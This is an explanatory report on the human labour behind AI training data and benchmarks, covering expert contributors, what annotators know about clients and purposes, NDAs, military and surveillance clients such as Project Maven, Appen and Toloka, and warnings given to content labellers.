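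Mercor and Surge AI sell expert data, so both have a reason to publish successes. Their experiments also compare a trained model with an untrained one, rather than with a model trained on cheaper material. Cheaper material may also help. *AgentMercury* (2026) trained two models on AI-generated business tasks and found gains on benchmarks unrelated to those tasks. This doesn't show that synthetic tasks are as good as a lawyer's, but if the lawyer had refused the job, the client could have recovered some of the benefit in other ways. Her work may therefore have made less difference than the model's improvement suggests.

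### Do private benchmarks speed up AI or inform the public?

FrontierMath's hardest tier no longer distinguishes between the best models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent of the revised Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 per cent. In November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 per cent of the original set, which was easier.

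Critics of Epoch's deal with OpenAI argued that the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark had helped make AI more capable, even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. Hard problems with reliable answers are scarcer than ordinary training data, and a developer that has them can test small models, unfinished models and new methods as often as it likes. Most of the benefit comes from this repeated testing during research, because a finished model's score comes too late to improve that model. Someone who wrote problems to warn the world about dangerous capabilities could have helped a company develop those capabilities sooner.

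Mercor's experiments give this argument some support, because engineers used an evaluation set to improve a training method. But the best single change to the method added 3.9 points, while training as a whole improved Mercor's two models by 10 to 12. Mercor concluded that the algorithm mattered less than the data. In this case, at least, writing tasks for training probably improved the models more than writing tasks for evaluation did.

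The case for the benchmark is that AI companies will measure their models whether or not anyone else can, so without independent tests the public would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what their models can do. One defender of FrontierMath thought that informing the world was probably worth speeding up AI progress somewhat, partly because how suddenly that progress happens matters more than when. On this view, a benchmark that gives governments and researchers time to prepare can reduce risk even if it makes powerful AI arrive slightly sooner.

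Claude's score also weakens the claim that access to FrontierMath was decisive. OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark, yet Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference of two problems is too small to show that Anthropic's model was better at mathematics, but Claude's score does show that a developer could get very good results without that access. The benchmark may still have encouraged every company to work harder on mathematics, though there is no way to test this.

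Both arguments depend heavily on who has access to the test. The public needs a trustworthy score for each important model, while a developer benefits most from being able to run the test whenever it wants, as OpenAI could with most of FrontierMath. If Epoch had kept all the problems to itself and tested only finished models, it could have told the public nearly as much while giving OpenAI less help. It would, however, have needed another source of funding.

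Some newer mathematics benchmarks avoid giving one company privileged access. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems over four days in October. It had thirty experts grade the answers and then published everything, including the problems and human solutions. GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven correctly. Developers can study the published problems, but the next round will use new ones.

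*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead uses 68 unsolved problems that anyone can read. Nobody has a solution to hand over, and a computer checks the proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent with a budget of $300 per problem. A developer can still use these problems to guide its research, but so can its competitors.

### Are experts training their replacements?

Most professionals who write AI data probably care more about their own jobs than about the pace of AI in general. A linguist who worked on OpenAI's models told The Information that he could think of three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't. "It feels like we're training models to replace ourselves," he said. The more immediate threat was to his data work, since he was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do.

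Vendors describe the work more warmly. Mercor's job advertisement *Research Engineer* compares the company's experts to teachers who pass on knowledge and experience to students, and calls this a new category of work. Neither description is false, but a lawyer could read both without learning that a client may want to sell a product that does legal work.

The tasks make that aim easier to see. Mercor's researchers planned the tasks in *APEX-Agents* by asking professionals how they divided their working time and sorting the answers into 18 kinds of activity. Robinson tells potential customers that expert data will make models "work more like professionals". A consultant who saw both documents would have little doubt about what the client was trying to automate, though she wouldn't know whether the client would succeed.

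So far, models can do many professional tasks but not whole jobs. After training on Mercor's 1,928 tasks, the larger model's single-attempt success rate on APEX-Agents rose from 16 to 27 per cent, so it still failed most tasks. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch.

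Mathematicians' work is already changing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Six per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. The figures also can't show whether more mathematicians have gained from AI by proving more theorems or lost opportunities because universities hired fewer people, or how much FrontierMath contributed to either.

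### What a client can say before the work starts

A client can accurately tell contributors who will receive a task, whether the recipients will also get the solution, and what the contract lets them do with each. For example, it can say whether it may train on the task, use scores on it to choose between model versions, use the solution to improve a grader, or share and resell the material.

Some of these statements are promises about future conduct, and a contributor may reasonably ask what happens if the client breaks them. But the client can make them without predicting its research results. OpenAI didn't need to know how well o3 would do on FrontierMath to say that it would own the problems and test its models on them.

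A client can only forecast how much a task will improve a model, whether the improvement will spread to other fields and whether anyone will lose a job as a result. It can give its best estimate, ideally with results from similar projects, but it should say how uncertain the estimate is. It should be equally careful with reassurance. Even if the work is only for evaluation, "this won't make AI more capable" is a prediction, and Mercor's use of its own benchmark shows how it could be wrong.

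Uncertainty about the result also doesn't justify hiding the purpose of the work. A company that orders thousands of legal tasks to build a better AI legal assistant knows why it is buying them, even if it doesn't know how many lawyers the assistant will put out of work.

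## What do annotators and expert AI trainers know about the client and the purpose?

Some contributors know whose product they are improving, while others aren't sure what kind of product it is. The difference seems to depend more on whether the work itself reveals the client than on pay or qualifications. Nobody knows what share of contributors know the client, because the main studies of data workers don't report it.

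### What surveys have measured

The closest thing to such a figure comes from Kenya. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers, conducted through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective. Seventy-nine respondents (59 per cent) said they had worked directly for at least one of five large technology companies, with no outsourcing firm or platform in between. Of these, 51 named OpenAI and 35 named Meta.

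This figure doesn't show what share of workers know their client. The count of 79 direct relationships seems high given how much of the trade runs through vendors, and some respondents may have counted outsourced work as direct. The researchers recorded "none of the above" for people who wrote that they had worked through an outsourcing firm, although such a worker may know that the client was, say, Meta. Someone who can name one client may have worked on several other projects without learning who ordered them.

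The main American study is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy organisation TechEquity. The union organises workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

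Many of the workers quoted in the study knew they were working on Google products, even when there were several companies between them and Google. Some were on the payroll of Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies workers to GlobalLogic, a Google contractor owned by Hitachi. One recalled a meeting where the man in charge of Google's rating projects warned them to work faster or lose their jobs.

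The study probably overstates how many American data workers know their client. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks, so people who rate Google's products were especially likely to see it. People with grievances were probably also more likely to answer. An online form that appears to be the study's questionnaire, *AI Raters Data Workers Survey*, says that one of its aims is to support "worker organizations working to build worker power". These biases don't make the workers' accounts false, but they make the percentages unreliable as estimates for the whole workforce.

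Ten per cent of the respondents would not even name their employer. Any survey on this subject will have the same difficulty, because a worker who has signed an NDA may know who the client is but be afraid to tell a researcher.

The study mostly records what people believed about the purpose of the work. Fifty-two per cent thought they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36 per cent thought it would take their own jobs. They may have worked this out from the tasks. One AI trainer in Texas, for example, had rated AI responses to tasks about rating AI.

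### What workers told interviewers

*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers for AlgorithmWatch, reports that workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform mostly do not know who the clients are. Bird and Schepers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, but they don't say how many interviewees did not know the clients. They also saw an internal document that named Google as an Outlier client.

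The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, reports that data workers often cannot find out which companies they label for, or whether a person or an AI agent checks their work.

In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) studied how missing information affects consent. They interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. From these interviews, they identified a type of person they call the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a real chance to refuse.

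Katie (a pseudonym) used to label data on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where anyone can post small paid tasks. While tagging photographs of border crossings, she realised that someone might use her work for a purpose she opposed. She had been free to decline the task, but had not known enough about it to see a reason to. Another participant, Fiona, was a paid content moderator who did not know that her decisions were training an AI system.

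Falen, by contrast, used her clinical knowledge to label data for a mental-health AI company. She knew the company was building tools for therapists and was glad to help. Ajmani and colleagues treat her as a rare case. She was an expert, but she also worked directly for the company building the system rather than through a vendor, and a single case can't show which mattered more.

The researchers recruited participants through researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people were likely to have opinions about AI already. Their interviews show that reluctant contributors exist and how a person becomes one, but three data workers are too few to show how common such contributors are.

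### Do pay and qualifications bring more information?

A highly paid expert might expect to learn more about a project than someone tagging photographs. In the documented cases, it doesn't work that way:

| Contributor | Pay | Did they know the client? |
|---|---|---|
| Sama staff in Nairobi | About $230 a month in one case | Yes, Meta |
| Search rater at Telus, Missouri | $14 an hour | Yes, Google |
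| Outlier contractors | $15 an hour in one British case | Mostly not |
| Katya, a writer hired by Mercor | Advertised from $45 an hour | No |
| Mathematicians who wrote the original FrontierMath problems | $300 to $1,000 per problem | Many did not |

Some low-paid workers in these five cases knew the client and some better-paid ones didn't, though five cases are too few to establish a pattern. The workers who knew were working with the client's products or software. The Telus rater compared two versions of Google's search results, and the Sama staff used Meta's own software. Katya wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics from scratch, and nothing in that work identified the buyer.

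Experts may therefore be worse placed than ordinary raters to identify the client, because more of their work starts from a blank page.

OpenAI's contractors fit this explanation. On Project Lily, described in the first of two investigations by Cox, they read a real ChatGPT user's message, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Anyone who did this for long would learn whose chatbot it was. Contractors are also told the immediate purpose in some detail, since the instructions state that a good reply should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm".

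Even so, a Lily contractor could know both the client and the purpose and still not know whether the people whose messages they were reading had meaningfully agreed to it. A person who worked with the messages told Cox that users probably had no idea a contractor might be reading them. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for before, which may include where the user lives. OpenAI filters out personal information but admits that the filter misses some.

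Less is known about what contributors to other companies' chatbots are told. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) traces how the company's hiring has changed. For an early study, Anthropic's researchers recruited workers on MTurk and later on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. For its Claude 3 models, the company said that "several data work platforms" were responsible for engaging and managing the workers. In that statement, it didn't name the platforms or say what they tell workers about the client.

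Qualifications set contributors apart less than one might expect. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, reports that 84 per cent of the American annotators surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had looked for experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as colleagues without advanced degrees. Joan Kinyua, a data worker, told two journalists investigating Mindrift that an annotator with a PhD earns the same as everyone else.

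Mindrift recruits "AI tutors" and "AI trainers" for its parent company, Toloka, a formerly Russian-owned data firm. In GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*, Kathryn Cleary and Marché Arends describe collecting 5,770 Mindrift job advertisements, which had only 238 different titles. Grouping advertisements with identical requirements and descriptions left just 144 distinct roles. Most of the workers they interviewed had waited months for a first task. Cleary and Arends concluded that mass recruitment can signal to potential clients that the vendor has people ready, whether or not it has work for them.

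An applicant to such a vendor may not know whether there is a client. Someone with a doctorate could pass the assessments, join what Mindrift calls its "talent pool" and earn nothing, because the company pays per accepted task. The advertisements can't show what Mindrift tells people once they have work, and most of the workers who described this to the reporters spoke anonymously.

Expertise does help contributors guess the purpose. One Mercor contractor in California told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the job was to train a model to choose job candidates as a recruiter would. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed, knew from her work as a researcher that AI companies were training models on her online community's discussions, which many of her fellow moderators did not know. But an expert's guess can be wrong, and it usually comes after the work has begun.

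Highly paid contributors may not be able to insist on answers either. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes better-paid contributors as including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work. An unemployed copywriter is more likely than a senior lawyer with plenty of clients to accept a project when the vendor won't name the buyer.

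There is very little systematic research on these experts. Oxford Economics asked annotators about their backgrounds, motives and aspirations, and the union study is mostly about people earning around $15 an hour. Most of what is known about experts at Mercor and Surge AI comes from journalists, who tend to hear from people with complaints.

### How the client's name stays hidden

Vendors give projects code names. Outlier has used Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun, and Privacy International lists Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst among the names that Kenyan labellers on Remotasks saw. Workers on Project Lily can see that the messages come from ChatGPT, so the code name hides little from them, but a worker sorting pictures of clothing may know the project only by its code name.

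Managers avoid naming the client when they talk to workers. The Meta project that Mercor closed early, code-named Musen, had about 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Futurism. One of them recalled that managers "kept stressing how happy the client was", apparently to encourage workers to stay.

Workers may not know which vendor they work for, because one vendor can operate under several brands. Privacy International reports that Taskup and DataAnnotation, two platforms that recruit labellers, are thought to belong to Surge AI. Respondents to the American union survey listed DataAnnotation among their employers. If Surge AI does own it, a worker who looked up DataAnnotation's clients would be researching the wrong company.

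NDAs make it harder for workers to put these clues together. One person may recognise a style guide, another a piece of software and a third an email address, and together they could probably identify the client. But a language specialist told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier strictly forbids its workers "to discuss our suspicions". Appen, another large vendor, tells its workers not to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups. Dias still found Brazilians checking facts for Meta through Appen, at about ten cents a post, by joining workers' groups.

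The restrictions can also apply outside work. *Data Workers' Inquiry*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, comes from a project in which data workers investigate and describe their own workplaces. It includes one worker whose NDA barred her from telling even her psychotherapist what she did. She recalls saying only that she worked for a call centre. The therapist could do little for her because she couldn't mention the graphic material she reviewed every day. The project collects testimony from people who chose to take part, so it can't show how often vendors write such strict terms or how often workers read them this way.

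Even an NDA with standard terms can silence people. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025) argue in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* that these agreements work largely through fear and self-censorship. Both have ties to Equidem, a labour rights organisation, and openly criticise the industry, but their argument is plausible. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has good reason to avoid saying anything that might breach the contract, whether or not a court would enforce it.

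One Digitive worker complained that NDAs had weakened their CV because they couldn't describe their work. An expert who can say only that she improved models "for a top AI lab" has the same problem when she applies for her next job.

Some secrecy within a project is easier to justify. Cox's second investigation quotes instructions that forbid contractors who check their colleagues' work on OpenAI projects from explaining why they suspect someone of using AI, because that would make cheating easier to hide. This is a reason to keep detection methods secret, but it has no bearing on whether workers should know the client's name.

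### What contributors want to know, and what they do about it

Many contributors want to know where their work ends up. Researchers found that nearly half of the MTurk workers they surveyed wanted more information about how their annotations would be used. An MTurk worker who had labelled satellite images told AWU-CWA and TechEquity, "I would love to see the end product and know it's not something horrible." An Outlier worker assumed that everything they worked on would eventually be used in warfare and by the police, which they opposed.

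On the Telus platform, Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage. Another project paid workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico between $2 and $20 for ten videos of a child doing something ordinary, such as kicking a ball. The footage might train a harmless video tool or a surveillance system, and a parent could not tell which. Appen did not answer Dias's questions about the projects' purposes or clients.

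The union study's demands focus more on working conditions. They include transparency about how long a project will last, whether it could lead to a permanent job, and how much more the client pays than the worker receives. They don't specifically include the client's name, perhaps because so many respondents already knew it was Google. Miceli, who told Dias that workers should know their client, also wants them to know how much profit their work generates.

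Longer paperwork may not help. Katie, who now campaigns for data workers' rights, told Ajmani and colleagues that most people on MTurk skip long consent forms because "time is money". She wants short forms that state the intended use of the data. A worker who earns $14 an hour loses $7 by spending an unpaid half-hour on a disclosure document, so a vendor that wants people to read it should pay them for the time.

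Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of information changes what people are willing to do. *Labor as Capital* reports an online survey experiment in which some participants were told that AI companies might train models on data from workplace surveillance. These participants said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. The experiment covered workers in general and recorded only what they said they would do. People who label data for a living and need the next task might behave differently.

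Contributors who distrust the purpose have few options. Katie stopped doing the border task and eventually became an activist. Sabrina kept moderating because the only way to keep her work out of AI training was to leave a community that mattered to her. She told the researchers that nobody should take her staying as consent.

One contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and at other times picked at random. They weren't sure that their bad ratings made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. We can't tell from a single anonymous account how common such sabotage is. The contractor said they felt guilty about doing this kind of work, and knowing only the client's name would not have relieved that guilt. A clear explanation before the job began might have led them to turn it down,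 or they might have taken it anyway because they needed the money.

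## What happened when data work turned out to serve armies and police?

Some people who would label pictures for a car maker would refuse to do the same work for an army or a police force. In four cases, journalists or workers have traced, or tried to trace, data work to such clients. The evidence is strongest for a Google contract with the Pentagon, because the vendor confirmed its link to the contract, which its workers had not been told about.

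### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to sort thousands of hours of drone video and help Air Force analysts choose targets. The software first had to learn to tell buildings, trees and vehicles apart. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had sent raw overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a vendor later renamed Figure Eight. CrowdFlower's workers identified the objects in the images, and the project started to show results within about a month.

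Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said clients could identify themselves but usually stayed anonymous. According to one former worker, people normally got a reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product "to help machines recognize it", but not the name of the company getting the data. Such a general reason could apply to a supermarket camera or a drone. Nonprofit Quarterly argues that the images were also too abstract for workers to tell what they were working on.

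Google had kept the contract quiet too, and most of its employees seem to have learned of it from press reports in March 2018. Several resigned. More than 3,100 signed a petition against the project, according to TechSpot's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones*. On 1 June Google announced that it would let the contract expire the following March.

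The protest changed what Google did but did not stop Maven. In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, a Google executive told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers after the news broke. This is weak evidence of their opinions, because workers who had labelled the images had no way to connect them with Maven. If they had known, they could have skipped the task, but they probably could not have made Google drop the contract. They would have had less influence than Google's engineers because they were contractors scattered across countries including Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, working through a type of website that can pay as little as $1 an hour.

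### Appen's military contracts

Figure Eight is now part of Appen, an Australian vendor that has had its own military clients. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) presents an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom. Its reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies awarded to Appen for language projects between 2005 and 2020.

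One, worth $145,000, was for work on the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications. Another covered the sale of a database of Somali telephone conversations, with transcripts, for building speech recognition systems. A third was an Air Force research project on speech and audio technology, which also mentioned Somali.

The contracts do not show which workers' recordings or transcripts went to the military. The article's headline says that African gig workers have been helping the US military, but the text says only that they may have been. The reporters also could not find out whether Appen's data helped process intercepted speech or had another use, such as training the plane's crew. They sent freedom of information requests to several military units. Most did not respond or found no records, and one returned 720 fully redacted pages.

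Ismail (a pseudonym) left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali audio for Appen at various times between 2015 and 2018, at first from a refugee camp in Kenya. The clips were short and unconnected. One might be about a market and the next about poor security in a city. He did not know who the client was, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for, but they never found out.

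US forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007, so a Somali refugee might well have strong feelings about such work, for or against. Ismail told the reporters that it is good to understand what a job entails, but they don't quote him as saying he would have refused.

His managers might not have been able to tell him much. Nine former Appen managers said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. Will (also a pseudonym), who managed teams of Somali workers, knew that some projects were for military agencies and thought most of them were peaceful. On one project, he felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get more answers.

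Appen did not respond to the Bureau. It does not appear to have replied publicly since February 2026, or to have announced any change in what it tells workers about military clients. In its most recent explanation, a June 2025 statement to an Australian television programme, Appen said that confidentiality obligations prevented it from naming clients and that it gave contributors "as much clarity as permitted". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia* (2025) reproduces the statement.

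### Border crossings on Mechanical Turk

Krystal Kauffman stopped labelling satellite and aerial images because she could see what she was labelling. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recounts starting this work on MTurk in late 2016 for a client called GeoHIVE. She had studied geology and enjoyed the work, which included looking for nesting cranes, whales and Galapagos tortoises.

One day her instructions were to mark border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert. Each set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents and came with no explanation of where the place was or why anyone wanted the crossings marked. She completed a few sets, began to suspect that the data would help someone catch the people who had made the tracks, and stopped doing any GeoHIVE tasks.

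Kauffman and other workers then looked into the company. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar, a satellite firm with contracts from the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Kauffman writes that she would not knowingly have worked for the military or Homeland Security.

Kauffman never learned who had ordered the border task. Maxar's *The Power of a Human Network* describes a similar one from around 2018, in which the crowd took under three hours to find 2,315 tyre tracks crossing Algeria's borders. The customer was looking for smuggling and human trafficking. It is unclear whether this was Kauffman's task. If it was, she might have objected less had she known the stated purpose, or she might have worried that border guards could use the same tracks to find migrants.

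GeoHIVE's connection to national security was public. The satellite company DigitalGlobe, now part of Maxar, set up GeoHIVE in 2015 and invited US citizens to analyse images in paid campaigns. Maxar's *Curious About the Buzz Over Crowdsourcing* says the aim was to help the US government and its allies protect "our national security interests". Maxar's *The Rise of the Hive* later named the Defense Department and the Canadian Wildlife Service as customers.

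But Kauffman came across GeoHIVE as a name in a list of small paid tasks, and its early jobs about wildlife gave her no reason to research its owner. Even GeoHIVE's recruitment page might not have warned her, because Maxar advertises uses there in wildlife, disaster response, infrastructure, and oil and gas, and mentions government customers but not defence.

### Facial recognition in Russia

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) reports that Toloka, a platform then owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, carried tasks from at least 2019 for NTechLab and Tevian, which supply software for Moscow's surveillance cameras. Many workers on Toloka could see the client's name.

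Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh labelled footage for the two companies or sent photographs of themselves. One task offered $0.50 for five photos from people of "Afro, Latino [or] Asian" heritage, whose faces facial recognition software tends to recognise less well. Another was to draw boxes around the bodies in a security camera image of a girls' dance class, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024).

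The names appeared often but perhaps not always. *Toloka gig workers train AIs* (2024), an article in the African newspaper The Continent, quotes Laura, a South African worker, as saying she was not told who the clients were. She was one of five African freelancers who said they did not know what their work was for, but nothing shows that any of them worked on tasks for the two surveillance companies.

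Workers also learn little from a company's name if they have never heard of it. Santosh (a pseudonym), a worker in India, had done tasks for NTechLab and was worried when the reporters told him that his work might have helped with political surveillance. He said nobody knew how the companies were using the data or "what they will do in future".

The Russian human rights group OVD-Info counted at least 19 people whom police detained in early 2024 after facial recognition identified them at commemorations of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The group also linked the technology to 454 detentions over protests in 2021, according to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*. The reporting connects Toloka's workers to the two companies and the companies to Moscow's cameras, but it can't show how much any worker's labels improved the software that identified a particular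 protester.

The EU sanctioned both companies in July 2023 for contributing to the repression of protesters. The reporters found evidence that an NTechLab task was still on Toloka in September. They dated one worker's screen recording by the news headlines that appeared on the phone.

Toloka replied that the companies' contracts were with its Russian subsidiary, and that they offered an "immaterial" amount of work while Yandex was moving its Russian clients to a new platform. That move began in December 2023. In March 2024, Yandex's Russian arm confirmed that it was still working with NTechLab. The split may have kept these tasks away from Toloka's workers abroad, but NTechLab could still get its data labelled.

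Toloka's workers elsewhere may not have learned much more about their clients since then. Reporters who investigated Toloka's recruiting arm, Mindrift, for GIJN concluded that the lack of transparency was deliberate.

### Could workers opt out?

Of the workers quoted in these four cases, only Kauffman says outright that she would have refused. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labellers Association, told the Bureau that a worker may discover too late that a project endangers other people or conflicts with their morals, and "then you're going to continue blaming yourself". A worker can reasonably want to avoid such work whether or not doing a small part of it unknowingly would make them complicit.

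Kauffman proposes that platforms let workers opt out of projects for weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already ask workers which devices they own, what music they like and where they shop, then use the answers to decide which tasks to offer them. She asks why she can't exclude herself from work she finds objectionable when she can be excluded from a task for not owning an iPhone.

Amazon Mechanical Turk already does something similar for adult content. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* requires clients to put a warning in the task's title, restrict the task to workers who have agreed to see such material, and prevent everyone else from previewing it.

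A filter for military and surveillance work could work the same way. The client would declare the category when it posted a task, and the platform would show the task only to workers who had accepted that category. This is stricter than Kauffman's proposal, because workers who had never thought about the question would not see the tasks. A platform other than Amazon Mechanical Turk would probably have to try it first, because Mechanical Turk closed to new customers in July 2026, according to its *FAQs*.

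Clients can already be selective about workers. Maxar shut down Tomnod, its volunteer platform, partly because customers wanted to know who was creating their training data. Maxar's *In the Blink of an Eye* says that GeoHIVE lets customers select their crowd. Kauffman is asking for workers to have a similar choice about clients.

Her filter would be harder to enforce than the one for adult content. A worker who finds nudity in an unmarked task can report it, but can't tell from a picture of a street whether the labels will go to a car maker or a police force. The platform would have to rely on clients' declarations, check some of them, and ban clients who lied. A vague rule against bad uses isn't enough. Toloka told the Bureau that it does not cooperate with companies that use it for unethical purposes, yet it had hosted tasks for NTechLab and Tevian for years.

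An honest declaration can also become outdated when someone resells the data. Appen said in its 2025 statement that it deletes data after delivery because the copyright belongs to the client, so it may have little control over how the data is used afterwards. Appen's *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models* was also still advertising ready-made datasets in September 2026. Someone who records a conversation for one of these datasets can't know who will buy the recording. Appen could forbid military use in its licences, or it could warn contributors that the data might have military buyers and hide the task from those who had opted out. The second option would be easier to honour, but those workers could miss out on a lot of jobs.

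Some data is useful to both armies and aid agencies. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes a public collection of more than a million satellite images. 642 GeoHIVE workers spent about 2,800 hours labelling places such as military facilities, border checkpoints, hospitals and zoos. The researchers hoped the data would help with disaster relief, but IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded their work.

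Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) likewise suggest in *xView* using their satellite dataset to find areas damaged by disasters, though most of the team worked for or with a Pentagon technology unit or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A client could truthfully call either project humanitarian, and a filter based only on intended use might miss both.

A second label, for work that a military, intelligence or police agency pays for, would have covered the IARPA project. It would also suit Kauffman, who objects to working for particular agencies as well as particular uses. But it would not cover NTechLab and Tevian, which are private companies, so a platform would need both labels.

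Kauffman accepts that some clients need secrecy, but a label on classified work can say "defence" without naming the agency or project. Sometimes even that would reveal too much. For example, anyone who saw a defence label on a large batch of Somali transcription would know that a military was interested in Somali speech. An agency that cannot accept this could instead hire people who know they are working for the government, though it would probably pay more and find fewer of them.

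The filter would also have to be safe for workers to use. Appen already asks for consent from employees who moderate explicit content at its site in the Philippines. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, found that Appen explained the risks, gave moderators 20 sample tasks and let them request a transfer. Since April 2025, its recruiters have also followed a written procedure for obtaining consent. Many workers still felt they had little choice but to take the assignments available. Appen puts workers there on unpaid leave between projects, so turning one down is a financial risk.

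## What are red-teamers and readers of harmful material told about the risks and the results?

Appen asks its moderators in the Philippines for consent before they handle explicit material, but on open platforms such as MTurk, whoever posts a task largely decides whether to warn people about such material. These contributors may also want to know the results of their work. For example, a red-teamer who gets a model to produce something dangerous might want to know whether the company fixed the problem before releasing the model.

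### The Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reports that some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers, who took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, labelled the passages so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. OpenAI later built the filter into ChatGPT.

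Sama and its workers disagree about how well it protected them. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said counselling sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to work faster. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

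*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a paper from OpenAI (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), states that counsellors vet all annotators, who learn about the risks before they opt in and may opt out at any point. The paper doesn't name OpenAI's vendors, so it is unclear whether this describes Sama. When Perrigo asked, OpenAI said its "previous understanding" had been that Sama's workers could refuse any work without penalty, and that Sama was responsible for their mental health care. This suggests that OpenAI had relied on what it believed Sama was doing.

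Workers who refused the work would probably have lost income. The most junior earned a basic $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. When Sama ended the contracts early, it moved most of the team to work without that bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the labelling was "a way to provide for our families".

A second project shows how a warning can become outdated. In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. According to Sama, OpenAI's instructions mentioned illegal categories only after the work had started. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. A warning based on the original agreement would not have prepared the workers for the illegal categories.

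Sama stopped doing content moderation in March 2023, but other people still do this kind of work. Zach Robertson, a doctoral student at Stanford, took a job writing reasoning questions for OpenAI and was surprised to earn $100 an hour. He concluded that graphic labelling pays poorly while abstract expert work pays well. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) also reports that Turkopticon, an organisation run by MTurk workers, told his group about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent.

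Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI's annotators now get better warnings. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that in December 2025 OpenAI did not disclose its main sources of new human-made data or the instructions it gives them.

### How task designers decide whether to warn

More is known about the people who post tasks on open platforms. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 of them, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in academia, and all but one were in the United States. They had designed tasks involving material such as hate speech, harassment and violence, mostly for MTurk and for Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. Nine had asked workers to write prompts that would make a model misbehave.

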